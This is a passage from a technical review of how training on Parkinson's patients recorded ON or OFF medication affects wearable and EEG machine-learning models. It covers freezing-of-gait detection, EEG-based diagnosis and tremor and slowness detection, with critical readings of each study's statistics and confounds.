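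These forms produce different sensor signals. In *Wearable Inertial Phenotyping of Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease*, Ielo, Bonanno and colleagues (2026) analyzed ankle recordings from 22 patients, all OFF medication. Their models distinguished akinetic freezing from the moving forms with a balanced accuracy of about 0.73 in people whose data were not used in training. If a drug changed the mix of forms, it would change the signals a detector has to recognize.

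Levodopa may well change the freezing that a wearable records. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that freezing is milder in the ON state but may involve more trembling. According to *The FOG-COA Protocol*, dopaminergic drugs partly relieve freezing in some people, do nothing for others and make it worse in others. *Role of prefrontal cortex in freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease* distinguishes freezing that occurs in the OFF state, freezing that does not respond to levodopa, and a rarer type that occurs in the ON state and calls for a lower dose. ON recordings therefore contain mostly the episodes that the dose failed to prevent, and a model trained on them could learn different features of freezing from a model trained on OFF recordings.

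### Detecting a freeze and predicting one

Borzì, Mazzetta and colleagues (2021) ran an early test across medication states in *Prediction of Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease Using Wearables*. Eleven patients with a motion sensor on each shin stood up, walked seven meters through a doorway into a narrow corridor, turned and came back. Two neurologists found 54 freezing episodes in the videos of patients off medication (OFF) and 41 in the videos of patients on medication (ON).

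The team trained one set of models to detect freezing and another to recognize the two seconds before an episode. A device that recognized this period could give a cue, such as a rhythmic sound, in time to help the patient keep walking. In the table, sensitivity is the share of freezing (or pre-freezing) samples that the model identified correctly, and specificity is the share of normal walking samples that it identified correctly.

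| Task | Tested on | Trained on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect freezing | OFF | OFF | 93.9% | 85.0% | 0.89 |
| Detect freezing | OFF | ON | 88.0% | 90.3% | 0.89 |
| Detect freezing | ON | ON | 93.7% | 91.8% | 0.93 |
| Detect freezing | ON | OFF | 96.2% | 89.0% | 0.93 |
| Predict freezing | OFF | OFF | 85.5% | 86.3% | 0.86 |
| Predict freezing | OFF | ON | 84.0% | 88.3% | 0.86 |
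| Predict freezing | ON | ON | 84.1% | 85.9% | 0.85 |
| Predict freezing | ON | OFF | 56.6% | 92.5% | 0.75 |

Training a model in one medication state and testing it in the other made almost no difference to the balanced accuracy of detection. Prediction got worse only when the model was trained on OFF recordings and tested on ON recordings. That model missed 43% of the pre-freezing samples, compared with 16% for the model trained on ON recordings. It also raised fewer false alarms, so a lower alarm threshold might recover some of the missed samples.

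The likely explanation is that levodopa improves walking between freezes. Before a freeze, steps become shorter and faster and the leg swings more slowly. Borzì and colleagues argue that the drug partly corrects this deterioration. Their matched models recognized an approaching freeze about six steps ahead in OFF recordings but only four in ON recordings. A model trained on mild deterioration can still recognize severe deterioration, but training only on severe cases produces a model that misses mild ones. Similarly, in the heart-rate example, a drug flattened the response to stress.

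The cross-state scores are probably too high. For matched training, the team left each test patient out of the training data. For cross-state training, the paper describes training on recordings from one state and testing on those from the other, which puts the same 11 people in both sets. This overlap could hide a loss in detection. It makes the drop in prediction more convincing, because prediction got worse even though the models had trained on the same people.

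### A cross-state test on new patients

Yang and colleagues avoided this overlap by using leave-one-subject-out testing for every model. Their 12 patients all reported freezing at least once a day, with episodes of five seconds or more. The patients did two tasks in each medication state:

- In the timed up-and-go test, they stood up from a chair, walked 2.5 meters, turned, walked back and sat down.
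- In the turning task, they made full turns on the spot for one minute, alternating direction.

Patients did some trials while also naming the pitch of spoken words, because divided attention provokes freezing.

The detector was a temporal convolutional network, which slides short filters along the signal to detect patterns. The filters in each successive layer combine points that are further apart in time, so later layers cover a longer stretch of movement. The network outputs a probability of freezing for every sample, 64 times a second. A second network then smooths this output, because the first tends to break one long episode into several short ones.

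The team reported two versions of the F1 score. The sample F1 compares the model's predictions with the expert labels moment by moment. The segment F1 counts a predicted episode as correct only if it overlaps a real one for more than half of the total time the two cover together.

| Tested on | Trained on | Sample F1 | Segment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF trials | OFF | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| OFF trials | ON | 0.65 | 0.53 |
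| OFF trials | Both | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| ON trials | ON | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| ON trials | OFF | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ON trials | Both | 0.69 | 0.64 |

On OFF trials, the ON-trained model did as well as the OFF-trained one, despite being trained on far fewer freezing episodes (77 against 205). This is good evidence that a model can learn much of what it needs about OFF freezing from ON recordings.

The results on ON trials are less reassuring because the OFF-trained model scored 5 points lower than the matched one, even though it was trained on nearly three times as many episodes. The gap might have been larger with equal numbers of episodes, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

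Pooled training brought no clear benefit, although it roughly doubled the amount of data. A larger study shows that one pooled model can work in both states. Reches, Dagan and colleagues (2020), in *Using Wearable Sensors and Machine Learning to Automatically Detect Freezing of Gait*, trained a model on pooled ON and OFF recordings from 57 patients. On 14 other patients, its AUROC was 0.95 for OFF recordings and 0.94 for ON. They did not train a model on one state alone, so their study cannot show whether training on both was necessary.

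Equal performance in the ON and OFF medication states is especially important if doctors use a detector to measure how well a drug works. A detector that missed a larger share of freezing episodes in the ON state would make the drug look better than it is.

Yang and colleagues calculated F1 for each trial and then averaged the scores, which may have hidden some differences between models. In a trial with no freezing and no false alarm, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and they do not report what score such a trial received. This matters because 213 of the 346 trials contained no freezing. If trials with neither freezing nor false alarms counted as perfect, they would raise the average in the ON state, where freezing is rarer, and make two models look more alike than they are at catching real episodes.

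### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between training a model on the medication state it was tested on and training it on the other state (p = 0.307 for the ON trials). They concluded that developers do not need training data from both states and could collect all of it from patients who are ON medication.

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large the difference could be. In the 11 patients with ON recordings, the average difference was 0.05 and the t-statistic was 1.07. The t-statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.047. This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in favor of the OFF-trained model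 to about 0.15 against it.

With this much variation between patients, the observed difference would have needed to exceed about 10 points to be significant. The team would have needed about 75 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Cordillet and colleagues' planned study, with 18 patients, would also be too small.

To show that two kinds of training are equally good, researchers would first decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable, say 5 points. They would then need a confidence interval that lies entirely within that margin, and the interval here is much too wide.

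The freezing data are even more limited than you would expect from the number of patients. One patient accounted for about half of the total frozen time across all of the study's recordings, including the trials with voluntary stops. Another patient never froze, and a third froze once, for less than a second. When the team tested the model on the patient who froze most, only about half of the frozen time was left for training.

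A difference of 5 points is also small compared with the effect of some routine training choices. In *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection*, Lin and Grewal (2026) raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.55 by using F1 instead of AUROC to decide when to stop training.

Recording only in the ON state would be easier on patients, who would not have to go 12 hours without medication, but it would capture fewer freezing episodes. Yang and colleagues' patients had about 4.5 episodes per minute when OFF and 2.2 when ON, so a team would need about twice as much recording time to collect the same number. Patients who freeze only when OFF would contribute none. The evidence therefore supports using ON recordings when no others are available, but it does not show that OFF recordings are unnecessary.

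### Changing the task does more damage

Data from the same 12 patients can also be used to compare the effect of changing medication with the effect of changing task. The team trained one model on the timed walk and another on turning in place, using recordings from both medication states, and tested each on both tasks. They also compared models trained with and without trials in which patients stopped on purpose. The table shows the sample F1.

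| Tested on | Matched training | Mismatched training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF trials | 0.66 (OFF) | 0.65 (ON) | 0.01 |
| ON trials | 0.76 (ON) | 0.71 (OFF) | 0.05 |
| Turning in place | 0.62 (turning) | 0.56 (walk) | 0.06 |
| Timed walk | 0.75 (walk) | 0.15 (turning) | 0.60 |
| Trials with stops | 0.63 (with stops) | 0.46 (without stops) | 0.17 |

The model trained on turning failed almost completely on the timed walk. The turning recordings contained no examples of someone walking forward, standing up from a chair or sitting down, so the model could not learn that these movements are normal. A shortage of freezing cannot explain the failure, since the turning recordings contained 179 episodes and the walking recordings 103. The timed walk includes a turn, which helps explain why the model trained on it did fairly well on the turning task.

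A model can distinguish walking from freezing without much difficulty once it has been trained on examples of walking. *A multi-level annotated sensor dataset of gait freezing manifestations and severity* describes a network that separated freezing from walking with an AUROC of 0.986 and from turning with an AUROC of 0.851. The failure on the timed walk therefore seems to come from a gap in the training data.

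The paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller loss on the turning task is significant. The difference is described as non-significant in the text, but the table shows a significant result for the sample F1. The t-statistic in that row is identical to the one for the timed walk, so it may be a copying error.

#### Voluntary stops

A patient's legs are still during akinetic freezing, as they are when the patient stops on purpose, so a model can mistake one for the other. Yang and colleagues asked patients to stop during some of the walks and turns, either when they chose to or when a researcher told them to. The model mislabeled 74 of the 210 stops as freezing when it was trained without stops, and 16 when it was trained with them.

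Including stops in the training data did not reduce performance on trials without them. Both models had a sample F1 of 0.67 on those trials, although the model trained with stops had learned from about 10 minutes of freezing and the other from 17. The team did not establish whether the model could distinguish stops from akinetic freezes specifically, which is the hardest case.

These comparisons suggest that medication state mattered so little for detection because patients performed the same tasks in both states. Training data from either state therefore included all the ordinary movements in the test. Levodopa changed how well patients moved and how often they froze, but not which activities they performed.

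### From one hospital to six others

The 2024 experiment kept the laboratory, sensors and annotators the same. In practice, all of these would change, often together with the patients' medication state. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* (Yang, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a detector performs under such changes.

The team trained the model at KU Leuven in Belgium on 85 patients, 54 of whom froze during the recordings. The data came from four projects with different walking and turning tasks, and included recordings of patients both on and off medication. In two of the projects, the patients did not wear motion sensors, so the team computed artificial sensor signals from motion-capture recordings. They tested the finished model on 256 patients in six outside cohorts.

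The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the model's and the experts' estimates of the share of time each patient was frozen. It was 0.886 for Leuven patients left out of the training but averaged 0.562 in the outside cohorts. The ICC for the number of episodes fell from 0.573 to 0.298. In trials without freezing, false alarms rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per trial.

If anything, the outside average slightly overstates performance, because the team tried three kinds of network and picked the one with the best average on those same outside cohorts. The other two averaged 0.494 and 0.438.

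The F1 score, however, improved in trials with freezing, from 0.291 in Leuven to 0.390 outside. The team attributes this to the higher share of frozen time in the outside recordings (20% against 11%), which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. A difference in the share of frozen time can therefore make a model look better even as its estimates get worse.

### Fine-tuning on 50 minutes of local data

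Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small amount of data from the new group. Yang and colleagues divided each outside cohort into seven parts by patient. They fine-tuned the Leuven model on recordings from six parts, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on the same recordings. The table shows the ICC for time frozen, and its last two columns give the results with 50 minutes of local data.

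| Cohort | Patients | Medication state | Sensors used | Tasks | Leuven model | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud | 25 | OFF | 5 | Walking with stops, turning | 0.481 | 0.761 | 0.444 |
| Stanford | 7 | OFF | 5 | Slalom, figure-eights | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.932 |
| Twente | 21 | OFF | 1 | Walking and turning, partly in daily activities | 0.610 | 0.838 | 0.961 |
| Xuanwu | 12 | OFF | 2 | Walking and turning | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.522 |
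| Federal University of ABC | 35 | ON | 1 | Turning in place | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.676 |
| Mobilise-D | 156 | ON | 5 | Turning in place | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.337 |
| Average | | | | | 0.562 | 0.732 | 0.645 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement in every cohort, to an average of 0.732. This is at the bottom of the range that earlier studies report between two human raters, 0.73 to 0.99. Most of the gain came with the first 50 minutes of data, while models trained from scratch leveled off only after 90 minutes, at 0.708. For the number of episodes, fine-tuning raised the average ICC from 0.298 to 0.623, compared with 0.407 for training from scratch.

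For time frozen, fine-tuning had the higher average, but training from scratch beat it in three of the six cohorts (Stanford, Twente and the Federal University of ABC). Fine-tuning's average is higher because it won by large margins at Radboud and Xuanwu. No single feature of the cohorts explains the pattern. Two of the three cohorts where training from scratch won had only one sensor, but Stanford had five. A clinic with 50 minutes of labeled recordings should therefore try both methods.

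Fifty minutes of recorded movement could come from five people at Stanford, with ten minutes each, or from 50 people in Mobilise-D, with one minute each. The fifty minutes do not include the time experts need to label the recordings frame by frame, which the team did not measure.

### What the six cohorts can and cannot separate

Before fine-tuning, agreement averaged 0.63 in the four OFF cohorts and 0.42 in the two ON cohorts. The study cannot separate the effect of medication from that of the task, because patients in both ON cohorts only turned in place, while every OFF cohort included walking. In the 2024 study, which had recordings of each task in both medication states, a pooled model scored lower on turning than on the timed walk, with a sample F1 of 0.58 against 0.72.

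The Leuven training data also included the ON state. Fine-tuning on local recordings, which came from the same medication state and the same tasks as the test, did not shrink the gap. After fine-tuning, the average ICC was 0.82 for the OFF cohorts and 0.55 for the ON cohorts. A mismatch in medication state is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement. The ON cohorts seem to be harder for any model, or their ICC may be lower for a statistical reason.

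The ICC depends on how much patients differ from one another. Suppose a model's estimate is 3 percentage points too high or too low for every patient. If the patients are frozen for 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, the model still ranks them correctly and the ICC is high. If they are frozen for 2%, 4% and 6% of the time, the same errors can change the order and the ICC is low. Patients in Mobilise-D were frozen for 4% of the recorded time, compared with 44% at Xuanwu, which could by itself explain part of the difference in ICC between these cohorts.

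#### Milder patients

Mobilise-D comes closest to isolating the effect of a difference between patients. The Leuven training data already included the same five sensor positions, turning task and medication state, and some Mobilise-D patients were recorded at Leuven. Yet the ICC for time frozen was only 0.426. The obvious difference is that the Mobilise-D patients had milder disease. Their freezing episodes lasted 0.98 seconds on average, compared with 3.19 seconds in the training data.

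Even people find such short episodes hard to label. When another expert labeled 29 of the Mobilise-D trials, the ICC with the original labels was 0.757 for time frozen and 0.543 for the number of episodes. The fine-tuned model did worse than the expert on time frozen (0.540) but better on the number of episodes (0.756).

#### Different definitions and familiar mistakes

A main problem at Stanford was the definition of freezing. The experts there appear to have labeled long periods of shuffling as freezing, whereas Leuven's definition required that the foot stop producing effective steps. The Leuven model missed many of these shuffling periods. This is a link shift caused by the annotators, because the same movement is labeled differently at the two sites. Fine-tuning adapted the model to Stanford's definition but also raised false alarms from 0.13 to 0.40 per trial without freezing.

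At Radboud, the model often mistook voluntary stops for freezing, even though the Leuven data included some stops. The team simulated an expert who deleted every false alarm in trials without freezing. This raised the ICC from 0.481 to 0.893, more than fine-tuning did. A real expert would probably improve it somewhat less, because the simulated one never made a mistake.

The effect of having fewer sensors is harder to isolate. The team filled in the missing channels with zeros, which may explain why the model raised many false alarms in the three cohorts with one or two sensors. In the Federal University of ABC cohort, it raised 4.8 per trial without freezing, and 1.2 after fine-tuning. But the average ICC before fine-tuning was higher in these three cohorts (0.62) than in the three with five sensors (0.51), so other differences between the cohorts evidently outweighed the number of sensors.

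The study reports no model trained on only one medication state. The Leuven data would allow a better cross-state test than the one from 2024, because one of the four projects recorded 38 patients in both states with the same tasks and sensors. That is about three times as many people as in the 2024 test, but only half the number needed to detect a 5-point loss reliably.

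## Detecting Parkinson's disease from brain recordings made ON or OFF medication

Freezing detectors that use motion sensors lose little accuracy when their training data come from the other medication state. The medication state of the training data made a much larger difference in a study of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease from brain activity. In *Beyond the Signal*, Kurbatskaya, Låder and colleagues (2025) trained one model on patients ON medication and another on the same patients OFF medication. The ON-trained model was right about four times in five and did almost as well on OFF recordings, while the OFF-trained model was close to guessing in both states. The team concluded that medication strongly influences what a model learns, but they tested so few people that chance could explain much of the pattern.

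The recordings are electroencephalograms (EEGs), which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They were made in laboratories, where people sat still wearing 32 or 64 electrodes, not with consumer wearables. A simpler device may be possible, because Anjum, Dasgupta and Mudumbai (2020), in *Linear predictive coding distinguishes spectral EEG features of Parkinson's disease*, needed only six electrodes and as little as two minutes of recording. But they also used laboratory data, and a headset worn at home would have to cope with movement and poor electrode contact.

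### The same patients on two days

Kurbatskaya and colleagues combined two public datasets, one from New Mexico with 25 patients and 25 controls, and one from San Diego with 15 patients and 16 controls. Each of the 40 patients had two recording sessions, one ON medication and one OFF. The OFF session took place after 15 hours without medication in New Mexico and at least 12 hours in San Diego. The 41 controls had one session each.

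If the ON and OFF recordings came from different patients, differences between them could reflect age, disease severity or skull shape rather than medication. Recording the same patients in both states holds these constant. The two recordings were still made on different days, but both laboratories varied the order, so neither state was always recorded first.

The team measured the strength of brain rhythms in five frequency bands: delta (1–4 Hz), slow theta (4–5.5 Hz), fast theta (5.5–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz). They used relative power, which is each band's share of the total, so the values stay the same if a better electrode contact doubles the whole signal. Measuring five bands at each of the 29 electrodes common to both datasets gave 145 features per recording.

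They used 70% of the people for training and the other 30% for testing, with both centers, both sexes and both diagnoses represented in each part. The two training sets contained the same patients and the same control recordings, and differed only in whether the patients were ON or OFF medication. For each training set, the algorithm chose separately which of the 145 features to use.

### A model that is equally poor in both states

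The paper gives percentages but not the number of people tested. The percentages fit a test group of 12 patients and 13 controls, which is also what a 30% test split would produce. The last two columns of the table show the counts that best match the published figures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Patients recognized | Controls recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON | ON | 80.7% | 8 of 12 | 12 of 13 |
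| ON | OFF | 76.0% | 7 of 12 | 12 of 13 |
| OFF | OFF | 56.2% | 6 of 12 | 8 of 13 |
| OFF | ON | 55.3% | 6 of 12 | 8 of 13 |

The OFF-trained model's accuracy differs by only 0.9 points between ON and OFF medication, and Kurbatskaya and colleagues suggest that it "may be more robust" in varied real-world use. However, a small gap between two groups is a sign of robustness only if the model does well on at least one of them, since a coin toss would also be equally accurate on both. For comparison, calling all 25 people healthy would be right for 13 of them, or 52%.

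The ON-trained model has the larger gap, 4.7 points, but is far more accurate in both states. A developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would therefore get less accurate results whether patients were ON or OFF medication.

Transfer worked much better from ON to OFF than from OFF to ON. On ON recordings, the model trained on OFF recordings scored 25 points lower than the model trained on ON recordings (55.3% against 80.7%). On OFF recordings, the ON-trained model scored 20 points higher than the OFF-trained one (76.0% against 56.2%). A team that tested only transfer from OFF to ON could have concluded that medication state is critical, while a team that tested only the reverse could have concluded that cross-state training is harmless.

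The models that predicted freezing also did badly when trained on OFF recordings and tested on ON recordings, but not the reverse. However, the OFF-trained freezing model did well on OFF recordings, while the OFF-trained model for detecting Parkinson's fails even on those. Its problem is therefore that it learned little of use from its training data.

### Medication as a hidden marker of diagnosis

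In the ON training set, every patient has taken medication for Parkinson's and no control has. Any effect of the drug on the EEG would therefore distinguish the two groups, so a model could learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Kurbatskaya and colleagues favor this explanation and attribute the ON-trained model's drop in performance on OFF recordings to "over-reliance on medication-related features".

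Such a model would be of little use for early diagnosis because undiagnosed people don't take the drug. Testing it only on medicated patients would not reveal the problem, since they would also have the drug in their systems. *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* (2026) and *Channel Selected Stratified Nested Cross Validation* (2026) used only ON recordings where the medication state was known, the first to reduce confounding by medication. Using only ON recordings makes the patients more alike, but it also makes medication a perfect marker of who is a patient. *TransformEEG* (2025) instead kept only the OFF recordings from the New Mexico data.

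The test on OFF recordings checks whether the model detected only the drug. If so, it would have treated unmedicated patients like controls. The model wrongly labeled about 1 control in 13 as a patient, so it would have flagged about one of the 12 OFF patients. It flagged seven, compared with eight when the same patients were ON. Most of what it learned therefore still worked after a night without medication. Some drug effects may last longer than a night, so the test can't rule them out, but short-lived effects explain very little of the model's accuracy.

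#### Can a model tell ON from OFF?

If the drug left a strong trace, a model should be able to distinguish a patient's ON recording from the OFF one. Two members of the team, Låder and Nese, had tested this in their 2024 bachelor's thesis, *Robust EEG analysis of Parkinson's disease*. They too found that ON training gave better results, but concluded that the EEG did not contain enough information to tell the two states apart. They also found that severely affected patients recorded ON strongly influenced what the model learned, so a few unusual patients could explain part of the ON-trained model's advantage.

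Other studies report widely different accuracies. *Resting-state electroencephalography based deep-learning for the detection of Parkinson's disease* reports up to 99.8% accuracy at distinguishing ON from OFF in the 15 San Diego patients. Dougalis (2026), in *Interpretable Electrophysiological Features of Resting-State EEG Capture Cortical Network Dynamics*, held out each person in turn and got 66.7% on the same dataset, with a confidence interval of 50% to 83%.

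How researchers divide the data can produce a difference this large. *MambaPD* (Zulfiqar, 2026) reviewed studies that used the San Diego data to detect Parkinson's. Several that split the recordings by window reported 99% or more, whereas a model using band power reached only 68% on new people. Distinguishing ON from OFF carries an additional risk because the two recordings come from different days. A model trained on part of each session can recognize that day's electrode placement instead of the drug's effect.

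Results still disagree even when data are split by person. In *Transformer-Based Classification of Parkinson's Disease from EEG Using BIDS-Formatted OpenNeuro Datasets*, Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say they kept each person's data together, yet they report an F1 score of 99.3% for sorting the San Diego recordings into ON, OFF and control. Dougalis's best accuracy on that three-way task was 52%. The two results are unlikely to both reflect how well a model would do on new patients, and Lee and colleagues advise caution about near-perfect scores.

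### Chance in a test of 25 people

With 25 people, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so the ON-trained model's drop from 80.7% to 76.0% amounts to one patient. Kurbatskaya and colleagues report the drop as highly significant (p < 0.0001), but a standard paired test on a net change of one person gives p = 1.

The published p-value probably comes from how the team estimated uncertainty. They drew 100 random samples from the same test group, with some people appearing several times and others not at all, and scored the model on each. Treating those 100 scores as independent evidence would make almost any difference look significant. The team also describes using 1,000 permutations, which cannot produce a p-value below about 0.001.

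The advantage of ON training is larger but also uncertain. On ON recordings, the ON-trained model classified 20 people correctly and the OFF-trained model classified 14 correctly. The 95% confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap, at roughly 59% to 93% and 35% to 76%. Both models were tested on the same people, which allows a more sensitive paired comparison, but its result depends on how often the models disagreed. If the ON-trained model was right about everyone the OFF-trained model got right, plus six more, p is 0.03. If each model was right about some people the other got wrong, p could easily be above 0.1.

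These calculations account only for variation in who was in the test set. The team divided the participants once, and with a different 56 people in the training set, the algorithm might have chosen different features and produced a much better OFF-trained model. Repeating the whole experiment with many random splits would show how often this happens and would require no new patients.

Average differences between the groups also give little reason to expect such a large gap. In *Medication-invariant resting aperiodic and periodic neural activity in Parkinson's disease*, McKeown, Jones and colleagues (2023) analyzed 26 patients from the New Mexico project. Patients had stronger alpha and beta rhythms than controls in both medication states, with no significant difference between ON and OFF.

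Much of the difference between patients and controls lay in the background of the EEG, which gets weaker as frequency rises. This background was higher in patients and fell more steeply. With eyes open, as in the recordings that Kurbatskaya and colleagues used, patients' background level was 1.00 standard deviations above the controls' both ON and OFF medication. The difference in steepness was 0.66 standard deviations ON and 0.64 OFF. Kurbatskaya and colleagues used relative power, which removes any difference in overall level, so their features did not include the clearest of these signs of disease. The difference in steepness remained, but it was about equally informative ON and OFF medication.

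### Differences between the two centers

Both models trained on people from both centers, so a difference in equipment alone cannot explain why one did better. But the drug's effect on patients differed between the centers. On a standard scale of movement problems, where higher is worse, the New Mexico patients averaged 24.8 OFF and 23.4 ON. The San Diego patients averaged 39.3 OFF and 32.7 ON, an improvement that *Measures of the coupling between fluctuating brain network organization and heartbeat dynamics* found significant.

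The two patient groups were therefore more alike when ON, with average scores 9.3 points apart, compared with 14.5 when OFF. This may have made it easier to find a pattern common to both. The explanation is speculative, partly because a neurologist scored the New Mexico patients and laboratory staff scored the others. Kurbatskaya and colleagues do not report results by center, and the test group would have included only four or five San Diego patients.

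The small improvement in New Mexico also makes these data a weak test of medication's effect. In *Alpha and beta EEG power reflects L-dopa acute administration in parkinsonian patients*, a fixed dose of levodopa lowered the average movement score from 25.0 to 13.9. Cross-state training might reduce detection performance more in patients whose condition changes that much.

Dougalis analyzed the San Diego data alone, using two sets of features. The standard set covers band power, synchrony between electrodes and simple voltage statistics. The dynamical set includes the steepness of the background, bursts of activity and interactions between rhythms. Each model in the table was trained and tested on recordings from the same medication state.

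| Features | Controls against OFF patients | Controls against ON patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| Dynamical | 67.7% | 71.0% |
| Both | 71.0% | 64.5% |

The two states differ by one or two people out of 31, and ON patients are easier to identify with only one of the three versions. The 24-point advantage of ON over OFF in matched training therefore did not recur at one of the two centers that supplied the original data. However, Dougalis used different features and a different type of model, and did not train on one state and test on the other.

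### Training on both states together

Zulfiqar labeled both ON and OFF recordings "patient" and trained five kinds of network on them, separately for each center. Each patient's two recordings stayed in the same part of the data. Accuracy was 67% to 71% in New Mexico and 60% to 70% in San Diego.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always predicted "patient" would be right about 66% of the time. Patients supplied two recordings each and controls only one, so about 66% of the windows came from patients. On the New Mexico data, the network that gives the paper its name correctly classified 82% of patients' windows but only 52% of controls', for a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Zulfiqar used the test data to decide which version of each network to keep. All five networks trained on both ON and OFF recordings, so the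 results don't show whether pooling the two helped.

Anjum and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence that one detector can work both ON and OFF medication. Their method summarizes how each point in the EEG signal depends on earlier points. It was 85.3% accurate on 27 patients and 27 controls from New Mexico, with no significant difference between ON and OFF sessions, and 85.7% accurate on 14 patients and 14 controls from Iowa, whose data were not used in training. With 27 patients, the comparison between sessions could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. But unlike the OFF-trained model of Kurbatskaya and colleagues, this detector was well above chance, so its similar performance ON and OFF medication is at least some evidence of robustness.

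## Tremor and slowness: more patients or more medication states

Parkinson's studies need clinicians to label symptoms, and clinicians have limited time. A research team can use that time to record new patients or to record more sessions with existing patients, perhaps in another medication state. Lonini, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Wearable sensors for Parkinson's disease*, compared these options for detecting tremor and slowness of movement (bradykinesia). Adding patients improved detection more than adding sessions, especially for slowness. However, the two comparisons started from different amounts of data, and the advantage of new patients looks smaller after accounting for this.

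### Six sessions around one dose

Lonini and colleagues recruited 20 patients and had usable data from 19. Patients did one session in the OFF state, after at least 12 hours without medication. They then took their usual dose and repeated the session five times, at least half an hour apart, as the drug took effect. Two to three weeks later, 14 of the 19 came back for a single session on their normal medication schedule.

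Each session had 13 tasks, including everyday activities such as walking, typing and folding towels, and clinical tests such as touching a finger to the nose. A clinician rated tremor and slowness in each arm from 0 to 4 during the tasks, while flexible sensors on the skin recorded movement. The team cut the recordings into five-second clips and counted any rating above 0 as a symptom. One sensor on the back of the more affected hand worked as well as a combination of sensors, so the team used only that one to compare the effect of adding people with the effect of adding sessions.

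The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 50 decision trees. The team always tested it on people who were not in the training data.

| Training data | Tremor (AUROC) | Slowness (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 10 people for tremor, 12 for slowness | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gain from more people | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gain from more sessions, tested on the same day | 0.03 | 0.02 |
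| Gain from more sessions, tested at the later visit | 0.03 | 0.02 |

For slowness, more sessions gave the same small gain on the same day and at the later visit. The gain was significant only on the same day (p = 0.053 at the later visit), but fewer people attended the later visit, so the p-value is no evidence that extra sessions help less on a new day. The case against extra sessions is the small size of the gain on both days.

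Adding patients probably helps because people show the same symptom in different ways. Slowness is especially hard to recognize in a new patient, since folding a towel slowly may be a symptom or just that person's habit. Tremor is easier to recognize from few examples because it has a characteristic rhythm. *Passive Monitoring of Parkinson Tremor in Daily Life* (Evers, Raykov and colleagues, 2025) reports that tremor also varies within a person, because the exact movement depends on which muscles are involved and can change within minutes. This may be why, for tremor, extra sessions helped about as much as extra patients.

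The benefit of adding people leveled off at around 10 to 12. The paper's results section describes this plateau, but its discussion section says accuracy tended to fall beyond ten people. With 19 people in total, it is hard to tell which is right. The slowness model trained on all the other patients had an AUROC of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.77), which is compatible with either a plateau or a small fall from 0.76.

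### Comparing equal numbers of sessions

The gain from adding people was measured from models trained on only three patients, while the gain from adding sessions was measured from models trained on as many as 18, when adding people had also stopped helping. A fairer comparison would keep the total number of sessions the same, for example by recording three people six times each or 18 people once each.

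In the published figures, models trained on three people, presumably with all of their sessions, scored 0.76 for tremor and 0.68 for slowness. Models trained on 18 people scored 0.79 and 0.73. Without the gain from extra sessions, the 18-person models would score about 0.76 for tremor and 0.71 for slowness. More people would therefore improve slowness detection by about 3 points and tremor detection hardly at all. This rough estimate combines separate analyses and could easily be off by a few points. Recruiting a new patient also costs more than recording another half hour with someone already wearing the sensors, so extra sessions may be better value than they appear in the table.

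The experiment can't isolate the value of recording a second medication state, because each extra session added more data as well as a different state. Comparing six OFF sessions with three OFF and three ON sessions from the same people would separate the two effects. The result might also depend on the model. Lonini and colleagues left neural networks out of these comparisons because networks need more data, but a network might make better use of the extra sessions.

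### A follow-up with 13 of the patients

*Role of data measurement characteristics in the accurate detection of Parkinson's disease* (Shawen, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the 13 patients from this study who had also worn an Apple Watch. A dose of medication lowered their average movement score from 28.8 to 17.9. The sessions therefore covered two clearly different states, and a weak drug response does not explain why extra sessions helped so little.

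Shawen and colleagues pooled all the sessions and varied the sensors, the sampling rate and the features, so their study did not repeat the comparison between people and sessions. However, they consider a change of 0.05 in AUROC potentially meaningful in a clinic, which gives a standard for judging the gains. By that standard, the gain from more people is large enough for slowness and just too small for tremor, while the gain from more sessions is too small for both. Adding a gyroscope, which measures rotation, to the hand sensor's accelerometer raised the AUROC for slowness from 0.63 to 0.67, about twice the gain from extra sessions.

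The choice of patients may matter as much as their number. Shawen and colleagues trained each model on 12 people, and their best AUROC for slowness was 0.68 at the hand sensor's full sampling rate. Lonini and colleagues had reached 0.76 with 12 people from the same study and the same kind of hand sensor. That 0.08 gap is as large as the gain from adding people in the original experiment. The teams processed the signals differently, however, so the patients may not account for all of it.

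### More people or more of the same person

Adding patients also helped with home recordings. *Rapid Dynamic Naturalistic Monitoring of Bradykinesia in Parkinson’s Disease* (Habets, Herff and colleagues, 2021) used data from Parkinson@Home, a Dutch study that filmed people doing whatever they liked in and around their homes. Twenty patients wore a motion sensor on the wrist for about an hour before medication and an hour after it. The model predicted from one minute of movement whether the patient had taken the medication. AUROC rose with the number of training patients and leveled off above 15, a somewhat higher number than in the clinic. Unscripted activities vary more than the clinic's 13 fixed tasks, which could explain why the model needed more patients.

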